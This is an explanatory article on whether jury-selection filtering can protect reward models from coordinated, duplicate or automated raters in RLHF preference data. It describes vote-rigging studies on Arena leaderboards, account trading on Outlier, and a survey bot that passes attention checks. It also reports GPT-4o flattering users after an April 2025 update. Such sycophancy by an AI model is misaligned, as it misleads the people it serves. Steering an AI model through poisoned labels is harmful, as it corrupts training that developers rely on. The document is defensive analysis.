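# Filtering coordinated raters from human preference data: does Condorcet-style jury selection protect reward models?

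## How do raters' choices become a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly chatbots, on people's judgements of their answers. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The term "rater" also covers any account that passes for a person. The recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers use thousands or millions of these labels to train a second program, the reward model, which scores any answer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that score well.

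Since the scores come from raters' choices, anyone who controls many rating accounts, or gets many raters to vote alike, gains some control over what the chatbot learns. One proposed defence is to remove the raters whose votes are not independent and trust the majority of the rest. This reasoning comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. How well the defence works depends on what a label records and how many people see each pair of answers.

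### One comparison, from prompt to score

Developers use human preferences where no answer key exists. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that a sum can be checked and software can be tested, but no similar check settles which of two poems is better. People can also judge an answer long before they could write a good one.

Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater picks A, and the dataset gains one row with the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. In many interfaces, raters also grade how much better the chosen answer is, sometimes on an eight-step scale, but developers commonly reduce the grade to a win or loss before training, according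 to Lambert in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The label records only which answer the rater thought was better, and both may be wrong.

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. To connect that number with raters' choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It starts by giving each item a positive strength, so that the chance of item i beating item j is i's strength divided by the sum of both. Writing each strength as e to the power r gives the form that reward models use:

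P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the gap between the scores matters, and adding ten to every score changes nothing. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance for A, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all labels:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

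Suppose the half-trained model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap of 0.8 means the model gives a probability of 0.69 that a rater prefers A. If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater picks B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Each label pushes on the gap with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model had given to that choice. Picking A widens the gap with a strength of 0.31, and picking B narrows it with a strength of 0.69, so a label that contradicts the model pushes more than twice as hard here as one that confirms it.

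Suppose ten raters judge the same pair and split seven to three for A. For those ten labels alone, the loss is lowest when P is 0.7. The score gap is then the log-odds of that vote share, ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The formula has no term for who cast the votes, so ten labels from one person count as much as ten labels from ten people, and coordinated labels change the scores in the same way as honest ones.

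A real reward model uses one network to score every answer, so a label on the sky question also shifts the scores of other answers with similar features, such as length or a confident tone. Training with only the Bradley–Terry loss is an old, simple method that still works very well. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models this way on 26 million preference pairs, and the best of them beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks.

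The last stage trains the chatbot itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward if the chatbot moves too far from the starting model. The reward model scores most of these responses without any human looking at them, so training also pushes the chatbot toward whatever biases the reward model has learned.

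### Who does the labelling

Companies buy most of the labels behind the best-known chatbots from specialist vendors. Lambert reports that a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and may run for six weeks, with detailed written instructions and weekly deliveries, and that buyers often discard much of the early batches. Few buyers publish the results, but the chipmaker NVIDIA did in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which used two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, and more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Academic groups often recruit through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Raters recruited there for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) earned $14 an hour.

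Volunteers also supply preference data. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor may vote for one, call a tie or reject both. The site reveals the models' names only after a vote (*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, 2026). The latest public release available when *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) was written holds 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) counts roughly 208,000 reactions in the published data from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government.

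These sites collect votes to rank models, but the votes can also be used to train them. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment run in autumn 2026, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot. Visitors voted on the results, and the agents then received the votes for three more days of training. After adjustment for answer length and formatting, eight of the ten chatbots had improved relative to a fixed reference model.

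Users of the finished product are the third group. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers side by side, and it has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025 OpenAI added the thumbs data as an extra reward signal in an update to its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger without anyone needing to cheat, and OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. OpenAI said that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards flattery because it can favour agreeable answers.

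### How many raters see each comparison

Usually only one rater judges each pair of responses. Xiao, Shi and colleagues observe in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) that a second rater for every pair would double the cost. To imitate the usual practice of collecting one label, the experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) took a dataset with four labels for every pair and kept one at random. Some datasets do have several raters judge the same items, mostly to study disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a large one, Community Alignment, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had the most raters per item, on a small set of open-ended questions.

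| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters per comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH (Anthropic) | 169,352 | 1 | *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1 | *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts | *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 3 to 5 | Wang and colleagues |
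| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | *ResponseRank* |
| Open-ended questions | 500 | 25 | *Artificial Hivemind* |

When only one rater labels a pair, there is no majority, and no way to tell whether a second rater would have disagreed. If two raters never judged the same pair, comparing them requires looking for similar habits across different material, which is much harder than counting matching votes. The workforce can also be small. Only 115 people produced the HH labels, averaging nearly 1,500 comparisons each.

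Preference data often lack even basic information about who voted. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data omit the voter's identity and that one person may have voted many times. An outside researcher with only the public file therefore can't look for linked voters the way a platform with account records can.

### What the usual checks catch

A gold question is a question whose answer the organiser knows, mixed in with the ordinary work or set as an entrance test. Huang and colleagues planted comparisons in which one answer was off-topic; voters passed 100 of 102 of these checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. The image dataset in *HPSv3* (2025) had a harder entrance test, in which candidates had to match professional artists' judgments on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone guessing at random would pass about once in 170 tries, while a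 candidate who agrees with the artists 80% of the time would pass about 63% of the time.

Such questions screen for attention and competence (here, the probability p that a rater picks the correct option). They are little help in judging whether a capable rater votes independently on the other questions. They also need a known answer, which preference questions often lack, a difficulty that *Users as Annotators* (2025) calls fundamental.

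Agreement checks require several labels for each pair but no answer key. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the comparison if those three differed too much. The remaining labels scored 0.89 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of that agreement comes from the filter itself, since it removes labels that disagree. A bigger problem is that the rule relies on the outlier being the bad rater. If three of five raters had agreed beforehand how to vote, the filter would keep their labels.

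### Four causes that look alike

Suppose a batch of labels keeps favouring answers that the developer considers worse. At least four different things could be going on.

Some rater error is random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side only 68% of the time, and only 59% when they had first called the winner "slightly" better. If a rater has one usual verdict on each pair and gives it with a fixed probability, a repeat rate of 68% implies a probability of about 80%. Random errors fall on both sides and cancel out as labels accumulate, though a small batch can favor one side by chance.

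Honest opinions that raters share do not cancel out. Reasonable people may disagree about an answer, but they may also share a weakness for long or confident ones, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' arena, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful work could also shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, and that agreement checks would miss the shift because the raters would still agree with one another. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not yet done so. In the HelpSteer3 data, Scale AI's raters tended to give firm verdicts, while Translated's raters tended to hedge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors' training caused the difference, though easier prompts could also explain it.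 A program that sorted those raters by voting style might well find two blocs, though neither had coordinated.

Raters may also share software. An automated rater is an account whose judgements come wholly or mostly from a program such as a language model. Wang and colleagues banned such tools, whereas Liu and colleagues let raters consult chatbots but not hand the decision over to them. A program may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared automatic judges with the people whose questions they were judging, and found that the judges chose personalised answers substantially more often. Two raters who paste their work into the same chatbot will therefore tend to make the same mistakes, even if they have never been in contact.

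"Coordinated raters" covers two forms of deliberate coordination, Sybil accounts and colluding raters. Sybil accounts are several accounts that one person or organisation controls and presents as different people. Colluding raters are different people who have agreed how to vote. Coordinated raters can also be automated, as when one operator runs many automated accounts, but an honest worker who relies on a chatbot is an automated rater and not a coordinated one.

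### The proposal

According to the jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows if the voters' competence is above one half and their votes are independent. Votes are independent if, once the correct answer is known, knowing one rater's vote doesn't help predict another's. Jury selection means choosing which raters' votes to count so that the group's decision is as accurate as possible. The proposal applies this to preference labels in three steps.

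1. Detect dependence. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 both right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 both wrong). A clustering filter groups raters by how alike their votes are and marks as suspect the groups that agree much more than independence would allow.
2. Exclude the suspect groups, along with all their labels.
3. Take the majority of the remaining votes on each pair and train the reward model on the result. Xiao and colleagues analyse this kind of training, in which one majority label replaces the separate votes. A pair that splits seven to three for A enters once, as a win for A, and the three dissenting votes leave no trace in the loss.

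## Who are the duplicate, coordinated and automated raters?

In the cases that journalists and researchers have documented, people who break the rules of rating platforms mostly want to earn more or work less. Steering a model is a third possible motive, but the evidence on it comes mainly from simulated attacks on public rankings. The motive matters for filtering because someone who runs five accounts to collect five wages has no reason to favour one kind of answer, whereas someone who wants to change a model does.

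### Extra accounts for extra pay

Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI, hires freelancers around the world to train and rate chatbots. It pays local rates, so the same task earns far more on an American account than on an Indian one. This gap supports a trade in accounts, which AlgorithmWatch investigated in *Scams and Shadow Workers*. Some dealers sell accounts outright. One asked $25 for an Indian account, and another asked $70 for a European one. In other deals, the owner keeps the account and someone in a poorer country does the work for a share of the pay. One man in Kenya said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half.

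The size of the trade is hard to estimate. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts, according to the passages quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Facebook's owner, Meta, then removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. A WhatsApp group that the reporters joined had about 1,000 members. One dealer claimed to prepare ten accounts a day for work, but another took $100 from the reporters and never delivered an account, so some of the advertised accounts may not exist. Business Insider also obtained internal documents showing that Scale AI had fought fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years and had barred people in some countries from certain projects.

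The largest operation that AlgorithmWatch describes belonged to a man who said he led a team of raters in Kenya. He complained that Outlier kept marking his accounts as fraudulent: "they blocked my 40 accounts." He is the only source for that number. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the people who do the work, Outlier did not answer directly. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification, that it watches for suspicious behaviour, and that it investigates flagged accounts and deactivates them where necessary. If the team leader was telling the truth, those checks catch some of these accounts, but nobody outside the company can say how many they miss.

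A traded account breaks the platform's identity rules, but its votes can still be independent. If 40 strangers each work one traded account and never discuss their answers, their votes are as independent as those of any other 40 raters, though they may be more or less competent than the platform expects. If one person works all 40 accounts, or a team leader tells everyone which answers to prefer, the votes reflect something close to a single opinion. A platform that traces all 40 accounts to one dealer still doesn't know which of these cases it has found.

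The damage one person can do with many accounts depends on how many raters see each pair. Suppose someone runs 40 of a platform's 400 accounts and the platform assigns work at random. With one rater per pair, they decide 10% of pairs. With three, they control a majority of the votes on only 2.7%. Extra raters per pair give good protection against someone who runs a small share of the accounts, but most preference datasets don't have them. In a workforce as small as the one behind Anthropic's HH dataset, 40 accounts would be more than a third of the raters.

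Some raters also submit junk because they want easy money. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore recounts an Inc. magazine report on a Scale AI project that trained Google's models. Internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024 describe contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". A former manager recalled that the company once "dumped 800 spammers" into a single team. Scale AI said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before customers received anything.

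Random clicking mostly cancels out, but some careless habits look like coordination. Two spammers who always click the left-hand answer will agree on every pair if both see the answers in the same order. A platform can turn that habit into random error by shuffling the order for each rater.

Accounts that look automated may be run by people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that survey researcher Leib Litman investigated apparent bots in online surveys and found people in other countries, often with little English, who wanted the payment. Litman also found Facebook posts offering worker identification numbers for Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

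### Software that saves effort

Other raters use only one account but have a language model do part of their work. The best recent measurements of this come from online surveys, which recruit from some of the same platforms as preference studies.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded when participants copied questions out of the survey and pasted text in, and they asked everyone at the end whether they had used AI. These two signs indicated AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. When Xu and Malkin asked a separate Prolific group to avoid AI, they flagged nobody in that group. They could not confirm individual cases, and they suspect that some people on Mechanical Turk ticked "yes" to the AI question without reading it.

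Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports much lower figures from a 2026 preprint by Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues. Prolific paid for the study and built the AI detector it used. In a trial, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and all 124 completed by people. The political scientist Sean Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine the tool.

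| Group | Sign of AI use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 participants on Prolific | Copying and pasting, or own admission | 8% | Xu and Malkin |
| 49 participants on Mechanical Turk | Copying and pasting, or own admission | 83.7% | Xu and Malkin |
| About 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies | Prolific's detector | Under 1% | Retraction Watch |
| 400 responses from Mechanical Turk | Prolific's detector | About 16% | Retraction Watch |

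The two figures for Mechanical Turk are far apart partly because Xu and Malkin flagged people who got help with their written answers, while Prolific tested its detector on surveys that software had completed from start to finish. The responses that the detector flagged on Mechanical Turk were worse than anything a current chatbot produced on the same questions, so Gordon suspects they came from crude scripts of a kind that existed long before chatbots.

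Older estimates for Mechanical Turk fall in between. Veselovsky and colleagues, cited by Xu and Malkin, estimated that 33–46% of workers there used a language model to summarise texts. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of specialists about collecting data from crowds, nine of the 155 respondents admitted that AI had filled in parts of their answers, though the organisers had not asked them to avoid using it.

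None of these studies measured preference labelling, where the rates could be higher or lower. Choosing the better of two answers takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so a rater has less to gain from using a chatbot. But judging two long technical answers properly can take a long time, and a chatbot gives a verdict in seconds. A click also leaves no pasted text for a researcher to find.

AI use can make participants' answers less independent. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would choose to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist or technologist, and six of those picked Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist or technologist. On a longer question about data handling, the suspected AI users' answers were also more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the rest, on a measure where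 identical texts score 1.

Shared software is the obvious explanation for the matching answers, but some could also come from one person with several accounts. In the main Mechanical Turk group, 40.8% of participants connected from closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. Xu and Malkin think this may point to coordinated participation. But an office or an internet provider can also put unrelated people on neighbouring addresses, so the addresses don't prove coordination.

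A fully automated rater needs no person at the keyboard. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers surveys on its own while posing as a plausible person. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, and Westwood warned that an operator could easily instruct such a program to bias a survey's results. Gold questions that only test whether a rater is paying attention are therefore unlikely to catch such programs.

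In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept Westwood's demonstration but dispute its implications. Westwood's program completed surveys it was given, which is much easier than keeping an account on a managed platform for months while the platform compares the account's devices, habits and answers with everyone else's. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their distinction is still useful for preference data, because a vendor that keeps the same raters for weeks can build up a history of each rater, unlike a website that takes votes from anonymous visitors.

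Simple checks still catch some people who use AI carelessly. In Xu and Malkin's survey, current chatbots answered the comprehension question correctly, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin suspect that these AI users had a chatbot do the writing and paid little attention to the rest of the survey.

### Votes meant to change a result

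The motive to steer ratings is easiest to see on public comparison sites. A high rank on Arena, also known as LMArena, brings an AI company publicity and customers. Several groups have worked out how many votes it would take to move a model up the leaderboard.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested vote manipulation on a public dataset of over 100,000 Arena votes. Raising a model by two or three places took fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes, under 2% of the total. With up to 10,000 manipulated votes, the most easily moved model climbed 20 places. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's text ranking now uses more than five million votes, so at the same rate, raising a model by two or three places could take up to 100,000 manipulated votes.

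Other estimates are lower. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that moving the fifth-place model up four places took 3,127 votes, while moving the lowest-ranked model in the test up four places took only 381. Low-ranked models usually have fewer votes, so each new vote changes their scores more. Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move, because a small gain in score carries them past several competitors. The number of votes needed therefore depends heavily on the model and the date.

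These figures also come from conditions that favour the attacker. In their main results, Fleisig and colleagues assume that the voter knows which models wrote the two answers, although Arena hides the names. For ethical reasons, they did not try to change any model's ranking on the live site.

Arena already runs bot detection and filters out answers in which a model names itself. Because the site picks the models for each comparison, anyone trying to help one model has to view many more comparisons than they can usefully vote on, and the site can track this behavior. Fleisig and colleagues propose adding verified logins, limits on viewing comparisons without voting, and a check for voters whose choices always help the same model, since an honest voter's choices should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. They admit that manipulation remains hard to detect if a group shares the work or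 a voter is dishonest only some of the time.

One experiment by Fleisig and colleagues involved no dishonest votes. If enough visitors choose prompts in a language that one model handles well, and vote for whichever answer is better, that model can rise by up to 15 places. As few as 500 such prompts shifted some ranks. A filter for unusual votes would not detect this, since each vote matches what an honest visitor would have chosen. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, which corrects the mix of questions without filtering voters.

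None of these vote counts carries over directly to a reward model. Arena's ranking uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, but it estimates one score for each model, so every vote moves the score of a specific model that an attacker can target. In a reward model, a biased label also shifts the scores of similar answers, so its effect isn't limited to a fixed target. Experiments on rankings therefore can't show how many labels it would take to create a particular bias in a reward model.

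None of the investigations or studies described here documents coordinated raters steering a production reward model. The account dealers wanted money, the people who pasted in chatbot text wanted to save effort, and the vote manipulation was a research exercise. The closest real event is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users, but that feedback came from ordinary users who were not coordinating. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because AI companies seldom publish records of who labelled what, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing a campaign.

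### What identity checks establish

Sybil accounts take their name from *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research. Douceur considered computer networks in which participants know each other only by the messages they send. A participant with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten, even if everyone must solve a hard puzzle at the same time to prove they are separate. If established participants vouch for newcomers instead, a large enough group of false identities can vouch for more of its own. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

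A labelling company can act as that central authority. Outlier asks for a name, an address, a phone number, an identity document and tax details before anyone starts work. This makes each additional account harder to open, which matters most to people who want dozens. A comparison site that accepts anonymous votes is much closer to the networks Douceur considered.

Even a perfect document check only establishes who opened the account. To learn who uses it later, a platform has to keep monitoring the account, and raters may object. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier's tracking and biometric checks in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, as Popular AI reported in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026). Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. By early November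 regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

Platforms can also look for accounts that share a device. Lin, Yang and colleagues, in *A Sybil-Resistant Truth Discovery Framework for Mobile Crowdsensing* (2019), tested this with volunteers who measured Wi-Fi strength at ten places using their phones. Eight volunteers were honest and had one account each. Two played attackers with five accounts each, so fake accounts outnumbered real ones by ten to eight. The researchers tried three ways of finding accounts that belonged together:

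- by tiny manufacturing differences in the phones' motion sensors
- by which places each account had measured
- by the order and timing of the measurements

All three methods reduced the error compared with a standard method that ignores duplicates, and comparing order and timing worked best. Each has weaknesses. Phones of the same model usually ended up in one group, even when they had different owners. In a worked example, the second method grouped an honest account with an attacker's three accounts because they had all visited much the same places. Comparing the timing separated the honest account from the attacker's.

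Because of such mistakes, Lin and colleagues reduce the influence of a suspect group and don't delete its data. In their example, two honest accounts report signal strengths of −84.48 and −72.41 at one location, while three fake accounts all report −50, a much stronger signal. The standard method gives an estimate of −56.06, close to the lie. Lin and colleagues merge the three fake reports into a single value of −50. They then give each group a starting weight of one minus its share of the accounts, which is 0.4 for the group of three and 0.8 for each honest account. The first estimate becomes:

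(0.8 × −84.48 + 0.8 × −72.41 + 0.4 × −50) / 2.0 = −72.8

Later rounds adjust the weights according to how well each group's reports fit the estimates. The fake value still has some influence, but the three accounts no longer have three times the influence of one. If the grouping was wrong and the three accounts belonged to honest strangers, their reports would count for less but would not be discarded.

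Lin and colleagues also separate greedy users from malicious ones. A payment scheme that makes duplicate accounts unprofitable removes a greedy user's reason to create them, but it doesn't deter a malicious user who is willing to lose money to change the result. Better pay rules for preference data could therefore reduce the trade in accounts without stopping a determined attacker.

Device grouping would need some changes before it could work on raters. Lin and colleagues' volunteers chose where to walk, so their routes helped identify them. A labelling platform often assigns the tasks itself, so two accounts may have the same task list only because of how it distributes work. Families and offices also share computers. Knowing whether two people share a device doesn't establish whether they think alike or decided separately.

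| Who is behind the accounts | Identity rules | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| One stranger working one traded account | Broken | Intact |
| One person working several accounts | Broken | Broken where two of the accounts judge the same pair |
| A team on traded accounts, all following one leader's preferences | Broken | Broken |
| Verified people who each consult the same chatbot | Intact | Weakened by shared errors |
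| Verified people who agree how to vote | Intact | Broken |

Identity checks can't detect raters who agree on how to vote but use their own accounts and devices, because their identities are real. Any evidence of the agreement would have to come from their votes or from a member of the group who reveals it.

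## What does the Condorcet jury theorem prove?

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet asked how likely the majority of an assembly or a court is to be right. His answer, the Condorcet jury theorem, is the main reason to trust a majority of ordinary raters after the coordinated ones are filtered out. Scholars forgot the result for over a century, until Duncan Black revived it in 1958 (Grofman, Owen and Feld, *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, 1983).

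### The conditions and the formula

Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, list five conditions:

- There are two options, and only one is correct.
- Before anyone votes, each option is equally likely to be the correct one.
- The votes are independent.
- Every voter has the same competence p.
- The option with more votes wins.

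If p is above one half, the chance of a correct majority rises with group size and approaches 1. The theorem uses odd group sizes so ties can't happen.

The most common modern version defines independence and competence conditional on which answer is correct, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). This makes the competence condition stricter, because jurors must be competent whichever answer is correct. If 80% of defendants are guilty and every juror always votes to convict, each juror is right 80% of the time overall but never when the defendant is innocent, and a thousand such jurors are right no more often than one. Similarly, a rater who always picks the longer answer is never right when the shorter one is better.

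For n voters, the chance of a correct majority is a sum over every possible number k of correct votes from (n + 1)/2 upwards:

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k of the n voters are right. With three voters and p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With five such voters, the probabilities of five, four and three correct votes are 0.168, 0.360 and 0.309, so the majority is right with probability 0.837.

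| Voters | Correct majority, p = 0.4 | Correct majority, p = 0.55 | Correct majority, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.575 | 0.784 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.593 | 0.837 |
| 11 | 0.247 | 0.633 | 0.922 |
| 25 | 0.154 | 0.694 | 0.983 |
| 101 | 0.021 | 0.844 | over 0.999 |

Majority voting needs many more voters when each one is less accurate. At p = 0.8, the majority of 13 voters is right more than 99% of the time. At p = 0.55, the majority of five raters, which is as many as most multi-rater preference datasets have, is right 59% of the time, only four percentage points better than a single rater. At p = 0.51, a majority vote needs about 6,800 voters to be right 95% of the time.

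### Why larger groups do better

Suppose two more voters join a group of three. They can change the result only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. With p = 0.7, the first three are wrong by a single vote 18.9% of the time, and the newcomers are both right 49% of the time, so they correct the result in 9.3% of cases. The first three are right by a single vote 44.1% of the time, and the newcomers are both wrong 9% of the time, so they make a correct result wrong in 4.0% of cases. The net gain of 5.3 percentage points raises the majority's probability of being right from 0.784 to 0.837.

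The same reasoning works for any odd n. With m for the smallest majority, (n + 1)/2, the recursion formula that Grofman and colleagues give simplifies to:

P(n + 2, p) − P(n, p) = C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]^m × (2p − 1)

Everything before the last factor is positive, so the sign depends only on 2p − 1. If p is above one half, each added pair of raters makes the majority more likely to be right. If p is exactly one half, the majority has a one-half chance of being right at any group size. If p is below one half, each added pair makes the majority less likely to be right, and a large group is almost certain to be wrong. The theorem therefore gives a reason to add raters only if they are usually right.

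By the law of large numbers, this steady improvement continues toward 1 rather than levelling off below it. If each of 100 voters has a probability p = 0.7 of being correct, about 70 vote correctly, which is 20 more than half. Chance typically moves that count by 4 or 5 votes. With 10,000 voters, the margin is 2,000 votes and chance moves the count by about 46. The margin grows in proportion to the number of voters, n, and the random variation only in proportion to √n, so a wrong majority becomes ever less likely. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) proves the limit with Hoeffding's inequality, which in its standard form caps the probability of a wrong majority at exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²).

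### Voters of unequal competence

Real raters differ in ability. Owen and colleagues proved that in large groups the average competence does the work of p. If the average is above one half, the majority's accuracy tends to 1, and if it is below one half, accuracy tends to 0. If it is exactly one half, accuracy can end up anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.61, depending on how competence is spread across the group. (The average also has to stay clear of one half as the group grows.)

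In a small group, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when the voters' average accuracy is above one half. Suppose one voter is always right and two are each right 28% of the time, independently of each other. Their average accuracy is 0.52, but the majority is wrong whenever both weak voters are wrong, which happens 0.72 × 0.72 = 51.8% of the time. Grofman and colleagues report that an average above 0.529 always makes the majority more often right than wrong.

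The result about averages implies that a filter can make the majority wrong by removing good raters. Suppose 60% of raters in a large pool have p = 0.7 and 40% have p = 0.3. The average is 0.54, so the majority of a large enough group is almost always right. If a filter mistakes half of the good raters for a coordinated bloc and removes them, the average falls to 0.47, and the majority of a large enough group is almost always wrong.

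### Giving better voters more weight

Counting every vote equally wastes information if the organiser knows that some voters are better than others. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out the best rule for this case, and Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, derive it too. Each voter gets the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

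and the option with the greater total weight wins.

The formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Both options start at even odds. A voter with p = 0.9 is nine times as likely to choose an option if it is correct as if it is wrong, so that vote multiplies the option's odds by nine. A vote from someone with p = 0.6 multiplies them by 1.5. If the votes are independent, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The rule picks the more probable option for every pattern of votes, so no other rule can be right more often.

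*On Optimality of Jury Selection in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with one voter who is right with probability 0.9 and two who are right with probability 0.6. A simple majority of the three is right 79.2% of the time, worse than the strong voter alone. If each vote is weighted by the natural logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, the strong voter gets a weight of 2.20 and each weak voter gets 0.41, so the strong voter always decides and the group is right 90% of the time. When both weak voters disagree with the strong one, the odds are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or four to one, in the strong voter's favour. It would take six voters at 0.6 to outweigh one at 0.9.

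Weak voters can still be useful. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, considers two strong voters who are each right 90% of the time and three weak voters who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one strong voter alone, but a weighted majority is right 92.7% of the time. Under the weighted majority, the weak voters decide the outcome only when the two strong voters disagree.

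A voter who is right with probability 0.5 gets a weight of zero, which is the same as exclusion. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so the vote counts toward the other option, because someone who is right 20% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 80% of the time. As long as votes are independent, excluding a rater is therefore optimal only if that rater guesses at random.

All of this requires knowing each voter's competence. *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, by Berend and Sapir, calls this assumption very restrictive and often far from met. Grofman and colleagues describe a way to estimate competence without an answer key, from how often a voter agrees with the majority. If the majority of the other voters is right with probability P, a voter with competence p agrees with that majority with probability pP + (1 − p)(1 − P). With P = 0.9, a voter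 at 0.7 agrees 66% of the time and a voter at 0.8 agrees 74%, so agreement rates rank the voters correctly. But this calculation assumes that voters are independent, and if coordinated raters supply the majority, the method gives them the largest weights.

### If nobody knows how good the voters are

Romaniega Sancho asks how probable the theorem's conclusion is before anyone has evidence about the voters. If each voter's competence is drawn independently from a distribution with an average of one half, such as the uniform distribution from 0 to 1, some voters are excellent and others are reliably wrong. Romaniega Sancho proves that, with probability 1, the majority's accuracy does not approach 1 as such a group grows, although some possible sequences of voters would satisfy the conclusion.

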